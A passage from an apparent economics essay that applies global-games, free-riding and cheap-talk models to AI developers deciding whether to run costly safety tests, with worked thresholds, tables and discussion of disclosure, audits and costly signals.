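The survey has this effect because it changes how developers explain their own costs. A developer with a cost of 4.55 now attributes 20 percent of the difference between its cost and 1 to its own bad luck, compared with 6 percent before the survey. It doesn't expect its rival to share that bad luck, so it is 86 percent sure that its rival's cost is lower than its own, instead of facing the even odds that had eliminated the high threshold. That is enough confidence for it to test if every developer with a lower cost does.

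If the public knows θ exactly, only the private noise remains, and the game again has independent costs. A single equilibrium is then guaranteed only if the noise has a standard deviation above 3.99. This matters for AI companies because suppliers publish the price of computing, which is the companies' most obvious shared cost. The global-game argument requires shared costs that are hard to observe, such as how long it will take to get a new kind of test working.

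Morris and Shin reply that the precision of public information matters only relative to that of private information. With τ = 1 and m = 1, there is again a single equilibrium if the standard deviation of the private noise is below 0.40, because each developer's own cost is then a better guide to its rival's cost than the survey is. There is also a single equilibrium if the standard deviation is above 3.57, because private differences are then so large. Between these values there are three equilibria.

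They also show that public information can have large effects without creating several equilibria. With τ = 2 and private noise of 0.5 again, raising the public estimate from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.49. Each developer already knows its own cost, so it learns nothing new about that, but it now thinks its rival's cost is likely to be higher. Such effects are largest just before several equilibria appear. At τ = 1.2, raising the estimate by only 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.37. Morris and Shin cite Chwe's study of advertising during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that many others are watching. Advertisers pay extra to reach such audiences if they sell products that people want to use because others use them.

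Kuhle finds that a more precise public signal can also have the opposite effect and ensure a single equilibrium. Differences in the players' prior opinions still favour a single equilibrium when he adds public signals to his model.

The effect of a surprise depends on the kind of shocks that move the shared cost. Yildiz's *Global Games* uses the term rank belief for a player's estimate of the chance that the other player's signal is below its own. With normal shocks, a developer whose cost is far below the public estimate has a low rank belief, because it thinks it was lucky and its rival's cost is higher. If τ and the private noise shrink together in the right proportion, this belief persists even when the developers know each other's costs almost exactly. For example, with m = 2 and noise equal to 0.28τ², the threshold approaches −1.65, so a developer with a cost of 0 skips even though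 Test is risk-dominant, although costs that far from the estimate would be extremely rare.

If the shared component sometimes jumps, so that its distribution has fat tails, a developer that sees a large surprise concludes that θ has moved and that its rival has seen much the same. This brings its rank belief back towards one half. Yildiz shows that after a large enough shock in favour of the risk-dominant action, rational players can choose only that action. A new tool that suddenly made testing much cheaper for everyone could therefore lead two developers who both skip testing to start investing in it, while a series of small savings might not.

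The argument from even odds can hold without a common prior. Morris, Shin and Yildiz showed in 2016 that it's enough for players to be sufficiently confident that they all hold roughly uniform rank beliefs, that the others are confident of this, and so on. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) extends their condition to games with very many players.

Players' own behaviour can also provide public information, for example when some act early and others watch. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, accept that such games often have several equilibria and look for predictions that hold in all of them and that could not be derived from the corresponding game with commonly known payoffs. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) finds that early moves need not bring back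 several equilibria if later players observe them imperfectly. If later players could see exactly how many of a large group of leaders had acted, they could infer the shared state and would face the original coordination problem again.

### Costs that developers can only estimate

So far, each developer has known its own cost exactly. In the original global games, players don't know even their own payoffs. Here, that would mean both developers have the same true cost θ, which takes into account, say, the harm they avoid by catching a dangerous fault, but each has only a private forecast of it. The noise would then be forecasting error rather than a real difference between the companies.

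Morris and Shin prove that as noise shrinks, the threshold approaches the same risk-dominant value whether developers know their own costs or forecast a common cost. The two versions diverge when noise is large. If developers know their costs, large noise means that their costs really are different, which helps produce a single equilibrium. If they are forecasting a common cost, large noise makes the forecasts uninformative. Each developer then ignores its forecast and relies on the public estimate, as if both had that cost for certain, so joint testing and joint skipping can both be equilibria. With m = 1 and τ = 1, there is a single equilibrium under known costs when noise is below 0.40 or above 3.57, but under forecasts only when it is below 0.34.

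Ui finds that if players know their own payoffs, a large enough variance guarantees a single equilibrium even when the correlation is zero. If they can only estimate their payoffs, the variance needed for a single equilibrium grows without limit as the correlation between their signals approaches zero.

### Information of unknown quality

A developer may not know how accurate the forecasts are. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, studies players who consider a range of possible accuracies and judge each action by its worst case. In his opening example, many players decide whether to invest in a project that pays each investor 2 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Conditions are good with probability one half, and the project succeeds only if they are good and more than two thirds of the players invest. Without further information, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone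 invests and one in which nobody does.

Now each player gets a private signal about conditions, and the signals could be anything from useless to perfectly accurate. For a player with a signal of bad conditions, the worst case is that the signal is accurate, because the project must then fail. For a player with a signal of good conditions, the worst case is that signals are useless. Half of the others have then received signals of bad conditions and will stay out, so the project fails again. Since the project fails in the worst case for both kinds of player, nobody invests.

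More generally, Ui finds that such ambiguity favours an action with a constant payoff, which in the testing game is Skip. Poor signals of known quality instead favour whichever action looked better at even odds before any signal arrived. If public estimates put the cost of testing below 1, poor forecasts of known quality would therefore encourage testing, while forecasts of unknown quality would discourage it. If public estimates favour Skip, poor forecasts of known quality can lead to several equilibria, but sufficiently ambiguous forecasts leave only one, with less testing.

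This prediction depends on Skip really having a constant payoff. In the testing game, Skip's payoff is 0 only by convention, because the private benefits of testing, including the accidents it prevents, are counted as a reduction in c. The convention doesn't affect the choices of players who maximise expected payoffs, since those depend only on the difference between the two actions' payoffs. But a developer that judges each action by its worst case would also consider the accident that might follow from releasing an untested model. If it knows least about the size of that accident, Test may be the safer action, and ambiguity could then lead to more testing.

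## Unequal developers, larger groups and free-riding

AI companies differ in ways they can all see, there are more than two of them, and one company's tests can make another's less necessary. Each of these facts changes the equilibrium thresholds, and the last can remove the thresholds altogether because it allows free-riding. Costs are independent again until the discussion of correlation at the end.

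### One developer with higher costs

Suppose that an established developer has costs uniform on [−6, 8], while a newcomer without a testing team has costs uniform on [−5, 9], and both know this. Each threshold has to be the best reply to the other. With k₁ for the established developer and k₂ for the newcomer,

k₁ = 10(k₂ + 5)/14 − 4 and k₂ = 10(k₁ + 6)/14 − 4.

The solution is k₁ = −11/24, or about −0.46, and k₂ = −1/24, or about −0.04. The established developer tests 40 percent of the time and the newcomer 35 percent, compared with 50 percent each when both had the lower range of costs.

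The developer with the lower range of costs has the stricter threshold. If both costs turn out to be −0.25, the newcomer tests and the established developer doesn't. Each developer's threshold depends on how likely its rival is to test, and the newcomer is less likely to test. Baliga and Sjöström find the same reversal in the arms race, where the state known to be less hostile can be the more aggressive one because it feels more threatened. The established developer still tests more often overall, since more of its possible costs lie below its threshold.

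The gap in costs can be of any size. If the newcomer's range lies g units higher, the thresholds are

k₁ = 1 − 35g/24 and k₂ = 1 − 25g/24,

so the established developer lowers its threshold 1.4 times as much as the newcomer, even though only the newcomer's costs have risen. At g = 2 the newcomer can no longer be a committed tester. Testing stopped when both developers' costs rose by two units, but here the established developer can still be a committed tester, which is enough to keep the rates at 29 and 21 percent. At g = 3.43 the newcomer stops testing. The established developer then tests only when it is a committed tester, 14 percent of the time, although nothing about its own costs has changed. The equilibrium remains unique throughout.

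With g = 1, a government subsidy of one unit per test leads to the same total testing whichever developer receives it. Subsidizing the newcomer brings both developers back to 50 percent, while subsidizing the established developer brings it to 54 percent and the newcomer to 46 percent.

### When every developer has to test

With more than two developers, it matters how many of the others have to test for testing to pay. In the harshest case, a developer gains A only if all the others test and loses L if even one skips. This might describe public trust in an industry that a single careless company can destroy. If there are N developers with the same prior and the same threshold, the other N − 1 all test with probability F(k)^(N−1), so the threshold satisfies

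k = S·F(k)^(N−1) − L.

On [−6, 8] this equation has one solution for any N. The best reply is now a convex curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so it crosses the diagonal only once. Unequal thresholds are impossible for the same reason as with two developers.

| Developers | Threshold | Chance that each tests | Chance that all test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | −3.74 | 16% | 0.4% |
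| 5 | −4.00 | 14% | 0.006% |

Adding a third developer ends nearly all testing except by committed testers. If each developer tested half the time, as before, the chance that both of the others test would be only 25 percent. That chance justifies a threshold of −1.5, at which each developer tests 32 percent of the time. The chance that both others test is then 10 percent, and the threshold falls to −2.97. It eventually settles at −3.74, where only 2 percent of developers test without being committed to it.

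On [−5, 4], a larger group brings back several equilibria. With two developers, the committed testers started a cascade that led everyone to test. With three, the committed testers guarantee only a 1/81 probability that both of a developer's counterparts test. This raises the threshold from −4 to −3.88, and the cascade stops soon afterwards. There are three equilibria, in which each developer tests with probability 13 percent, 77 percent or 100 percent. The middle one is a tipping point. With five developers it rises to 93 percent, so developers need more confidence in each other to reach joint testing.

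Large groups do much better when a shared component, such as the price of computing, drives their costs. A developer at the threshold then can't tell whether its cost is high or low compared with the others', so it gives itself a chance of 1/N of having the highest cost in the group. Only in that case do all the others test, and the threshold is

k = S/N − L.

This is −0.67 for three developers and −2 for five. If θ is uniform on [−6, 8] and the private noise is tiny, all three developers test 38 percent of the time and all five test 29 percent of the time, compared with less than half a percent when costs are independent. Correlation helps because the group no longer needs several independent draws to all be low.

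### When some of the others are enough

Often a developer doesn't need every other company to test. Suppose each rival that skips testing takes an equal share of the sales a careful developer loses, and each rival that tests contributes equally to the industry's reputation. The value of testing then rises in proportion to the share of rivals that test. The expected share equals the chance that any one rival tests, so the threshold equation is again k = S·F(k) − L, which doesn't depend on N. The threshold on [−6, 8] is therefore 1 whether there are two developers or fifty. A larger group makes the share more predictable, but a developer that maximises its expected payoff doesn't gain from that.

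When the requirement lies between these extremes, a small change in it can greatly affect how often developers test. Suppose there are five developers with costs on [−6, 8], and testing gains a developer 6 if at least three of the five test and loses it 4 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each developer tests 85 percent of the time. If at least four must test, each does so only 15 percent of the time.

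Raising the requirement from three developers to four makes it much harder to meet. If all five developers test half the time, a developer that tests has a 69 percent chance that at least two of its four rivals will join it, but only a 31 percent chance that at least three will. A developer with a cost of 1 needs a 50 percent chance to be willing to test. It so tests when three are required, which makes the requirement easier to meet and draws in developers with higher costs. When four are required, it skips testing, and others follow. A regulator could therefore increase testing a great deal by recognising a safety standard once a majority of companies have adopted it, instead of waiting for nearly all of them.

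### Free-riding

In all these games, testing by others makes a developer's own tests more worthwhile, but it could plausibly make them less worthwhile. In Tsoy's model of a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, the supplier's safety training adds to each firm's own. Each further batch of data reduces accidents by less than the one before, so a firm that receives a safer model has less reason to improve it. His profit formula also implies that a firm has less reason to improve safety when a competitor's product becomes safer and cheaper to run, because the firm loses sales and any reduction in its own accident rate then applies to a smaller business.

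For two developers, suppose that their models share most of their faults and that one company's tests are enough to find them. If the rival skips, testing prevents an accident and is worth 6 more than skipping, before cost. If the rival tests, further tests find nothing new, and the developer gives up 4 that it could have earned by launching first. In the symbols used so far, A = −4, L = −6 and S = −10. The threshold for a developer that expects its rival to test with probability p is

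k = pS − L = 6 − 10p,

which falls as the rival becomes more likely to test. The committed types are the same as before. Developers with costs between −4 and 6 now want to do the opposite of their rival, and Baliga and Sjöström call them opportunistic types.

When both developers' costs are known to be 1, this is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Testing corresponds to swerving, and both developers skipping corresponds to a crash. The game has two equilibria in which one developer tests and the other skips, and a third in which each tests with probability one half. The developers may agree that one of them should test but disagree about which one.

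Private costs on [−6, 8] settle the matter, and each developer tests if its cost is below 1. The threshold equation is k = 6 − 10(k + 6)/14, and its only solution is 1. If the thresholds were unequal, subtracting one best reply from the other would give

k₁ − k₂ = (5/7)(k₁ − k₂),

which is possible only if both sides are zero. Elimination also reaches the threshold through the same rounds as in the Stag Hunt, though for different reasons. A developer with a cost just above −4 tests because its rival might be a committed skipper, and one with a cost just below 6 skips because its rival might be a committed tester.

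The two games give the same threshold on [−6, 8], but changes in costs affect them very differently. The table shows the chance that each developer tests.

| Change | Stag Hunt | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Only the second developer's costs rise by 1 | 40% and 35% | 60% and 35% |
| Both developers' costs rise by 1 | 25% and 25% | 46% and 46% |

A general rise in costs has a direct effect of 7 points. The Stag Hunt magnifies this to 25, while free-riding reduces it to 4 because each developer partly makes up for the other. When the developers' costs differ, free-riding instead magnifies the difference. The gap in their testing grows to 25 points, compared with at most 5 in the Stag Hunt. The developer with lower costs knows that it can't rely on its rival, so it tests more, and the rival takes advantage by testing less. In the arms race, Baliga and Sjöström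 describe the less hostile state as intimidated and the more hostile one as emboldened.

### Who tests when costs are similar

If the range of costs is narrow, private information no longer decides who tests. On [−2, 4] there are no committed types, since every developer would test if its rival skipped and skip if its rival tested. A threshold of 1 for both is still an equilibrium, but there are two others, in which one developer always tests and the other never does. The best-reply line now has a slope of −10/6, so a small difference between the developers grows. If one has a threshold of 1.5, the other's best reply is 0.17, and the first then raises its threshold to 2.39. Within a few rounds, the first tests at every cost and the second at none.

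The lopsided equilibria guarantee one test, whereas when both developers use a threshold of 1, neither tests in a quarter of cases and both test in another quarter. But in a lopsided equilibrium, the developer that tests may be the one with the higher cost, and neither company has a reason to volunteer for the role permanently.

Committed types at only one end of the range were enough for a single equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but they may not be with free-riding. On [0, 6.5], where a few committed skippers ended all testing in the Stag Hunt, free-riding produces three equilibria. Both developers can test 36 percent of the time, or either one can test 92 percent of the time while the other never does. The range [−3, 8] also contains committed skippers but no committed testers, but it is wider than 10 and the equilibrium is unique. Each developer tests 43 percent of the time, whereas neither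 would test in the Stag Hunt. With free-riding, skipping can't spread to everyone because a developer that expects its rival to skip wants to test.

### Free-riding in larger groups

If one company's tests are enough for the whole industry, having more companies gives each one more opportunities to leave the job to someone else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), the theory makes two fairly robust predictions: in a larger group, each player is less likely to contribute, and the probability that anyone contributes is also lower. Experiments support the first prediction but usually find no evidence for the second.

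The testing game suggests one possible reason. Suppose that testing is worth 6 to a developer if nobody else tests and −4 if anyone else does. The next table compares a known cost of 1 with private costs drawn uniformly from [−6, 8], in the equilibrium where all developers follow the same rule.

| Developers | Known cost: each tests | Known cost: at least one tests | Private costs: each tests | Private costs: at least one tests |
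|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 65% | 40% | 78% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% | 31% | 84% |

Both predictions hold when the cost of testing is known. When costs are private, each developer still tests less in a larger group, but the chance that at least one tests rises, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer that has a low cost of testing or would test anyway. This is reassuring only if the models share the same faults, because otherwise one company's tests do little for the others' customers.

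Requiring more contributors can also reduce free-riding. In *The Difficulty of Easy Projects*, Dziuda, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2021) study projects that succeed if enough people contribute. Everyone enjoys the benefit, and each person's cost is private. For standard distributions of costs, they find that a sufficiently valuable project is more likely to succeed when it needs more contributors. The exceptions are distributions in which extremely high costs are unusually common.

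For example, suppose a joint audit of the industry is worth 6 to each of two developers, whether or not they contribute, and the cost of contributing is uniform between 0 and 5. If one contribution is enough, a developer benefits from contributing only when the other doesn't. Each developer therefore contributes only if its cost is below a threshold of 2.73, and the audit takes place 79 percent of the time. If the audit needs both contributions, neither developer can free-ride. In one equilibrium, both contribute whatever their costs, and the audit always takes place.

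Dziuda and colleagues give the general equation in their appendix. A person's threshold equals the value of the project times the chance that their contribution decides the outcome. When everyone has to contribute, this becomes the equation for the group Stag Hunt with L = 0. Requiring everyone to contribute therefore replaces free-riding with a problem of trust. The audit example also has an equilibrium in which neither developer contributes. This equilibrium disappears if a few types have negative costs and would contribute whatever the other developer did. If there are committed skippers instead, the audit could fail entirely.

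According to the paper's abstract, government grants can also make valuable projects less likely to succeed. If a grant pays for part of the audit, fewer companies have to contribute, and each has more reason to let the others pay.

*Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that need a certain fraction of their members to take part at a private cost. It examines the best scheme an organisation could use if members must be willing to report their costs honestly and follow its instructions. As the group grows, the chance of success under this scheme approaches one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls. Even where it approaches zero, organisation can substantially benefit groups of limited size.

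### When correlated costs work against thresholds

When costs are independent, a developer's best reply is to follow a threshold, whether it wants to match the others or free-ride on them. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2016), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, prove that a threshold equilibrium then exists for any number of players. When costs are correlated, a developer with a high cost also expects its rival to skip testing. This further discourages it from testing in the Stag Hunt, but encourages it to test if it wants to free-ride.

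Take a developer with a cost of t whose rival uses a threshold of k₂. As before, F(k₂|t) is the chance that the rival's cost is below k₂, given the developer's own. Testing is worth

6 − 10·F(k₂|t) − t.

If the developer's cost rises by one unit, testing becomes one unit less attractive. But the rival also becomes less likely to test, and each percentage-point drop in the rival's chance of testing adds 0.1 to the value of testing for the developer. If that chance falls by more than 10 points, the rise in cost makes testing more attractive overall, and the developer's best reply may no longer follow a threshold.

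*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) uses the same comparison in a two-player contribution game, where contributing brings a benefit of 1 only if the other player doesn't contribute. The model limits the variance so that a player's belief changes by less than one unit for each unit of change in its own cost. Each player's best reply is then a threshold strategy, and an equilibrium exists even if the players have different priors.

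Baliga and Sjöström's Theorem 4 gives conditions under which the free-riding game has exactly one equilibrium and both players use thresholds in it. As in their condition for the Stag Hunt, F₁ is the density of the rival's cost and F₂, which is zero or negative, is the effect of the developer's own cost on its belief. The theorem requires

F₁(s|t) − F₂(s|t) < 1/|S| and F₁(s|x) − F₂(x|t) < 1/|S|

for all possible costs s, t and x. In the Stag Hunt, F₂ was added to F₁ and offset it. Here it is subtracted, so more correlation makes both inequalities harder to satisfy. With independent costs they reduce to the familiar bound on the density.

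The first inequality keeps F₂ small enough that the best reply to a threshold is also a threshold. It also keeps the slope of the best reply between −1 and 0, so the two developers' best-reply curves can cross only once. The second inequality rules out the remaining possibility, an equilibrium in which neither developer uses a threshold.

When correlation is strong, developers can coordinate on more complicated rules. Suppose θ is uniform on [−6, 8] and private noise lies between −1 and 1. In one equilibrium, of a kind that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the first developer tests at costs below 1, while the second tests at costs below −4 and between 1 and 6. At a cost of 0, the second developer is 88 percent sure that the first will test, so it skips. At a cost of 2, it is only 12 percent sure, so it tests. In effect, the developers divide the work: the first tests when costs are low for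 both, and the second when they are high. The reverse division is also an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the first developer tests at every cost below 6 and the second tests only when it is a committed tester.

Liu and colleagues work out an example with normally distributed costs that translates directly into the testing game. With S = −10, a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold equilibria depend on the correlation between the costs as follows.

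| Correlation | Equilibria in thresholds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.22 | both developers at 1 |
| 0.22 to 0.78 | both at 1, or one high and one low |
| above 0.78 | one high and one low |

The first boundary is exactly where the conditions of Theorem 4 stop holding. At a correlation of 0.5, the unequal thresholds are 5.33 and −3.33, so one developer tests 81 percent of the time and the other 19 percent. Above a correlation of 0.78, the equal thresholds are no longer an equilibrium, because a developer with a cost slightly above 1 is so confident its rival will skip testing that it prefers to test.

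In that example, a threshold equilibrium always exists. Liu and colleagues show that one need not exist if only one player responds to the other. Suppose a contract rewards one developer with 1 for testing, regardless of what its rival does, so it tests whenever its cost is below 1. The other developer is a free-rider with the payoffs used so far. At a correlation of 0.9, the free-rider's only best reply is to test at costs below −3.75 and between 1 and 5.75. At a cost of 0, it thinks the first developer has a 66 percent chance of testing, so it doesn't test. At a cost of 3, it puts that chance at only 20 percent, so it tests even though testing is more expensive. Since the first developer's rule never changes, this is the only equilibrium.

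Baliga and Sjöström's earlier draft, *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), gives the same reason for the arms race. A very hostile state expects an equally hostile opponent, and if a clash would be damaging enough, it may back down where a milder state would not.

A known difference between the developers can restore both thresholds and uniqueness. Suppose the private noise still lies between −1 and 1, but the newcomer's costs are more than 2 units higher on average. The newcomer's cost is then always above the established developer's. Suppose also that the shared component varies enough for both developers to have committed types at each end. An established developer with a cost just below 6 knows that the newcomer is a committed skipper, so it tests. A newcomer with a cost just below 6 expects this and skips, which gives established developers with slightly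 lower costs a reason to test. The process continues until the established developer tests at every cost below 6 and the newcomer tests only at costs below −4.

*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Harrison and Jara-Moroni, 2021) extends this to larger groups. If the players' payoffs differ, a single equilibrium remains as the noise vanishes. Each player has a different threshold in this equilibrium, and the differences in payoffs determine the order of the thresholds. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) extends the global-games method to groups that combine both motives, such as an industry in which some companies test only if others do and some test only if nobody else will.

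## Talk, disclosure and outside evaluators

So far the developers have chosen without communicating. Suppose each can first tell the other what it plans to do. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

### Aumann's objection

Talk may not lead developers to test, even when both have a known cost of 2 and prefer joint testing. If each promised to test and was believed, each would want to keep its promise. But Baliga and Sjöström cite a 1990 argument by Robert Aumann that communication is particularly difficult in a Stag Hunt, because each player wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. A developer that has decided to skip testing, perhaps because it distrusts its rival, would therefore still promise to test, so its rival learns nothing from the promise.

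The objection doesn't quite apply to the payoffs used so far, because a developer that skips gets 0 whether or not its rival tests, and so gains nothing from a lie. It has a reason to lie only if it benefits from the rival's tests, for example because they prevent an accident that would bring strict rules for the whole industry. We can add this benefit, μ, to the payoff of any developer whose rival tests. With μ = 0.5 and a cost of 2, the payoffs are as follows.

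| | The other tests | The other skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 4.5 | −6 |
| **Skip** | 0.5 | 0 |

A developer receives μ whether or not it tests, so the thresholds and equilibria stay the same. Only its reasons for talking have changed, since a developer that skips testing now gets 0.5 if it persuades its rival to test.

The symbol μ comes from the arms race game, where it is what a state gains by building weapons when the other doesn't. It also determines how many states always build. In the testing game, μ must therefore equal the amount by which the highest possible cost exceeds A, which is 0.5 when costs range from 0 to 6.5. The two games then match in the types' preferences over outcomes as well as in their choices, so results about talk carry over.

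Private costs make the objection more serious. A developer with a cost of 6.3 will skip the tests whatever anyone says. If it promises to test and so persuades a rival with a cost of 2 to test, the developer gains 0.5 and the rival loses 6.

### Why a simple division fails

Baliga and Sjöström label the two possible messages Dove, which is conciliatory, and Hawk, which is aggressive. They prove that the messages cannot be made informative simply by having developers with low costs say Dove and those with high costs say Hawk whenever the multiplier condition holds. Under this condition, fear of committed skippers ends all testing when there is no talk.

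Committed skippers are supposed to say Hawk, but they want whichever message makes the rival more likely to test. They will therefore say Hawk only if it makes the rival at least as likely to test as Dove does. Two developers that both say Hawk will both skip, because each knows that the other's cost is high, so Hawk can meet this condition only if developers that say Dove often respond to it by testing. The proof shows that this is impossible, because the developer on the dividing line would have to be indifferent between the two messages, and it cannot be while committed skippers still prefer Hawk. With a single dividing line, both developers end up skipping whatever they say.

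### The Dove and Hawk equilibrium

Baliga and Sjöström's solution is to divide the types into three groups, with the lowest and highest costs sending the same message. Take costs uniform on [0, 6.1], so that μ = 0.1 and 1.6 percent of developers are committed skippers. Without talk, nobody tests. With talk, there is an equilibrium with these groups:

- Developers with costs below 4.72, 77 percent of the total, say Dove and test if the rival also says Dove.
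- Developers with costs between 4.72 and 5.47, 12 percent of the total, say Hawk and test only if the rival also says Hawk.
- Developers with costs above 5.47, 10 percent of the total, say Dove and then skip.

In their model of an arms race, Baliga and Sjöström call these types normal, fairly tough and very tough. The very tough group includes the committed skippers and some types close to them. The next table shows what happens when two developers meet.

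| | Rival below 4.72 (Dove) | Rival from 4.72 to 5.47 (Hawk) | Rival above 5.47 (Dove) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 4.72 (Dove)** | both test | both skip | the rival skips |
| **From 4.72 to 5.47 (Hawk)** | both skip | both test | both skip |
| **Above 5.47 (Dove)** | only the rival tests | both skip | both skip |

After each pair of messages, each developer's choice is a best reply to the other's. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, each expects the other to skip, so both skip. If both say Hawk, each knows that the other's cost is below 5.47 and that the other is therefore not a committed skipper, so they can test together.

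After both developers say Dove, each knows that its rival is either a normal type or a very tough type pretending to be normal. The rival tests with probability 0.88, so the cost threshold for testing is 10 × 0.88 − 4 ≈ 4.83. All normal types have costs below this threshold, and all very tough types have costs above it. The fear that a rival will skip testing doesn't spread from type to type, because the types with costs between 4.72 and 5.47 said Hawk. Their absence leaves a gap in the range of possible costs, which stops the spread just as gaps between separate cost levels do.

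The messages must also be best choices. Here are the average payoffs of one developer from each group.

| Cost | Dove, then test if the rival says Dove | Hawk, then test if the rival says Hawk | Dove, then skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **2.56** | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 5 | −0.08 | **0.14** | 0.08 |
| 5.8 | −0.78 | 0.04 | **0.08** |

A developer with a cost of 2 gains a lot from joint testing. It says Dove because most rivals do, and it accepts the risk of testing alone. A developer with a cost of 5.8 gains little from testing and mainly wants its rival to test, so it also says Dove. A developer with a cost of 5 would gain 1.1 from joint testing but lose 9 by testing alone. It cares most about matching its rival, so it says Hawk, which guarantees that both make the same choice, usually to skip testing.

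The dividing lines are the costs at which a developer is indifferent between two of these plans. Let n, h and t be the shares of the normal, fairly tough and very tough groups. A type with cost c is indifferent between Hawk and an insincere Dove if

h(A + μ − c) = nμ,

which holds at 5.47. It is indifferent between Hawk and a sincere Dove if

n(A + μ − c) − t(L + c) = h(A + μ − c),

which holds at 4.72.

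Baliga and Sjöström find the three tactics in diplomatic history. They describe Britain as a sincere Dove in 1912, when it tried to avoid a naval race with Germany. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", the Germans responded like Hawks, and a race followed. In 1935 Hitler was an insincere Dove when he accepted a limit on the German fleet of 35 percent of the British one. Reagan publicly denounced the Soviet Union, as a Hawk would, and later reached successful arms-control agreements with it. These cases illustrate the tactics but don't show that the governments followed the equilibrium.

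### The limits of talk

Baliga and Sjöström's Theorem 2 states that the probability of restraint can be brought as close to 1 as desired by making μ small enough. In the testing game, a small μ means that committed skippers are rare and that other developers gain little by deceiving a rival. The table shows how quickly the benefit of talk shrinks as μ grows. Where there are two equilibria of this form, it uses the better one.

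| Highest possible cost | Committed skippers | Say Hawk | Both test | One tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.01 | 0.2% | 3% | 85% | 8% |
| 6.1 | 1.6% | 12% | 61% | 16% |
| 6.2 | 3.2% | 19% | 52% | 16% |
| 6.3 | 4.8% | 29% | 46% | 12% |

Just above 6.3 this kind of equilibrium disappears. On [0, 6.5], where 7.7 percent of developers are committed skippers, three groups no longer help.

Even when committed skippers are rare, talk doesn't guarantee testing. Every cheap-talk game has babbling equilibria, in which everyone ignores the messages, so here nobody tests. On [0, 6.1] there is also a second equilibrium with three groups, in which 47 percent of developers say Hawk and both developers test in only 48 percent of pairs. The developers would need to understand the messages the same way, including the odd convention that two hostile announcements lead to cooperation.

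Committed skippers will exploit some normal types in any equilibrium where talk helps. Baliga and Sjöström explain that a committed skipper will never reveal itself if doing so makes its rival skip, so its rival must sometimes test alone. All types still gain on average, because without talk they would all skip and get 0.

Talk also helps only if the distrust comes from uncertainty about what the other side wants. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model with one by Schelling in which a false alarm can set off an attack. If developers feared that a rival would skip its tests by mistake, for example because it had planned its launch date badly, an honest statement of the rival's intentions would not reassure them.

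### Making a cost public

On [0, 6.5], where this kind of talk fails, verified information can still make testing possible. Suppose an auditor publishes one developer's cost before either developer chooses. As noted earlier, if that cost is below 5.23, there is an equilibrium in which the developer tests and its rival does too, unless the rival is a committed skipper. The public cost is below 5.23 with probability 0.805 and the private cost is below 6 with probability 0.923, so both test with probability

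0.805 × 0.923 ≈ 0.74,

compared with zero before. Joint skipping also remains an equilibrium.

This is the testing version of the eighth footnote in Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper. They add there that if both costs become public, both states can refrain from building unless one of them is a type that always builds. With costs on [0, 6.5], making both public would lead both developers to test in 85 percent of pairs, so publishing only the first cost achieves most of what publishing both would.

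Leaving μ aside, the average payoff rises from 0 to 2.10 for the developer whose cost is public and to 2.23 for its rival. A developer with a cost below 5.23 would therefore disclose its cost if it could prove it. Developers with higher costs would stay silent, but the rival would correctly infer from their silence that their costs were above 5.23.

A certificate that one developer's cost is below 5.23 works as well as publishing the exact figure, because every type that could receive it is willing to test. A certificate that the cost is below 6 isn't enough. It shows that the developer isn't a committed skipper, but the rival may still be one, so a certified developer with a cost of 5.5 would skip. That deters rivals with costs near 6 from testing, which in turn deters types of both developers with lower costs, until nobody tests. If both developers have certificates for costs below 6, however,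 they can both test.

Publishing an action can be even more effective than publishing a cost. If the rival sees the first developer test before making its own choice, it tests at any cost below 6. When μ is zero, the first developer again tests when its cost is below 5.23, and both test in 74 percent of pairs. But both developers skipping tests is no longer an equilibrium, because a rival that sees the first developer's tests has no reason to doubt them. When μ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 5.69 and the share of pairs to 81 percent, because by testing, the first developer now also gains the benefit of the rival's tests.

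### Costly signals

A developer that cannot prove its cost may still be able to signal it through its actions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains trust between states using costly signals, which are gestures that require a sacrifice an untrustworthy state would not find worthwhile. In his 1997 model, not building weapons in the first round can be such a signal.

Suppose that each developer in the testing game can publicly spend 0.5 before choosing, and that both test if both have spent it. With testing costs on [0, 6.5] and μ = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which the 92 percent of developers with costs below 5.95 spend the money, so both test in 84 percent of pairs. A developer that would skip testing regardless could spend 0.5 to deceive its rival, but this would work 92 percent of the time and gain 0.5 each time, an average of 0.46, which is less than it spent. If the required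 spending were only 0.3, skippers would spend it too, and it would not distinguish them from testers.

The cost needed to make the signal credible therefore depends on how much developers who skip testing gain from a rival's tests. If they gained 3 instead of 0.5, the signal would have to cost almost 2.8. Even then, there is still an equilibrium in which no developer sends the signal or tests.

Burning money costs every type of developer the same amount. A signal would be less wasteful if it were more burdensome for developers that skip safety tests than for those that run them, and letting outsiders inspect the company could be such a signal. Any developer that allows inspection loses staff time and risks leaks, but one that has skipped its tests also risks being found out.

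### Evaluators inside the companies

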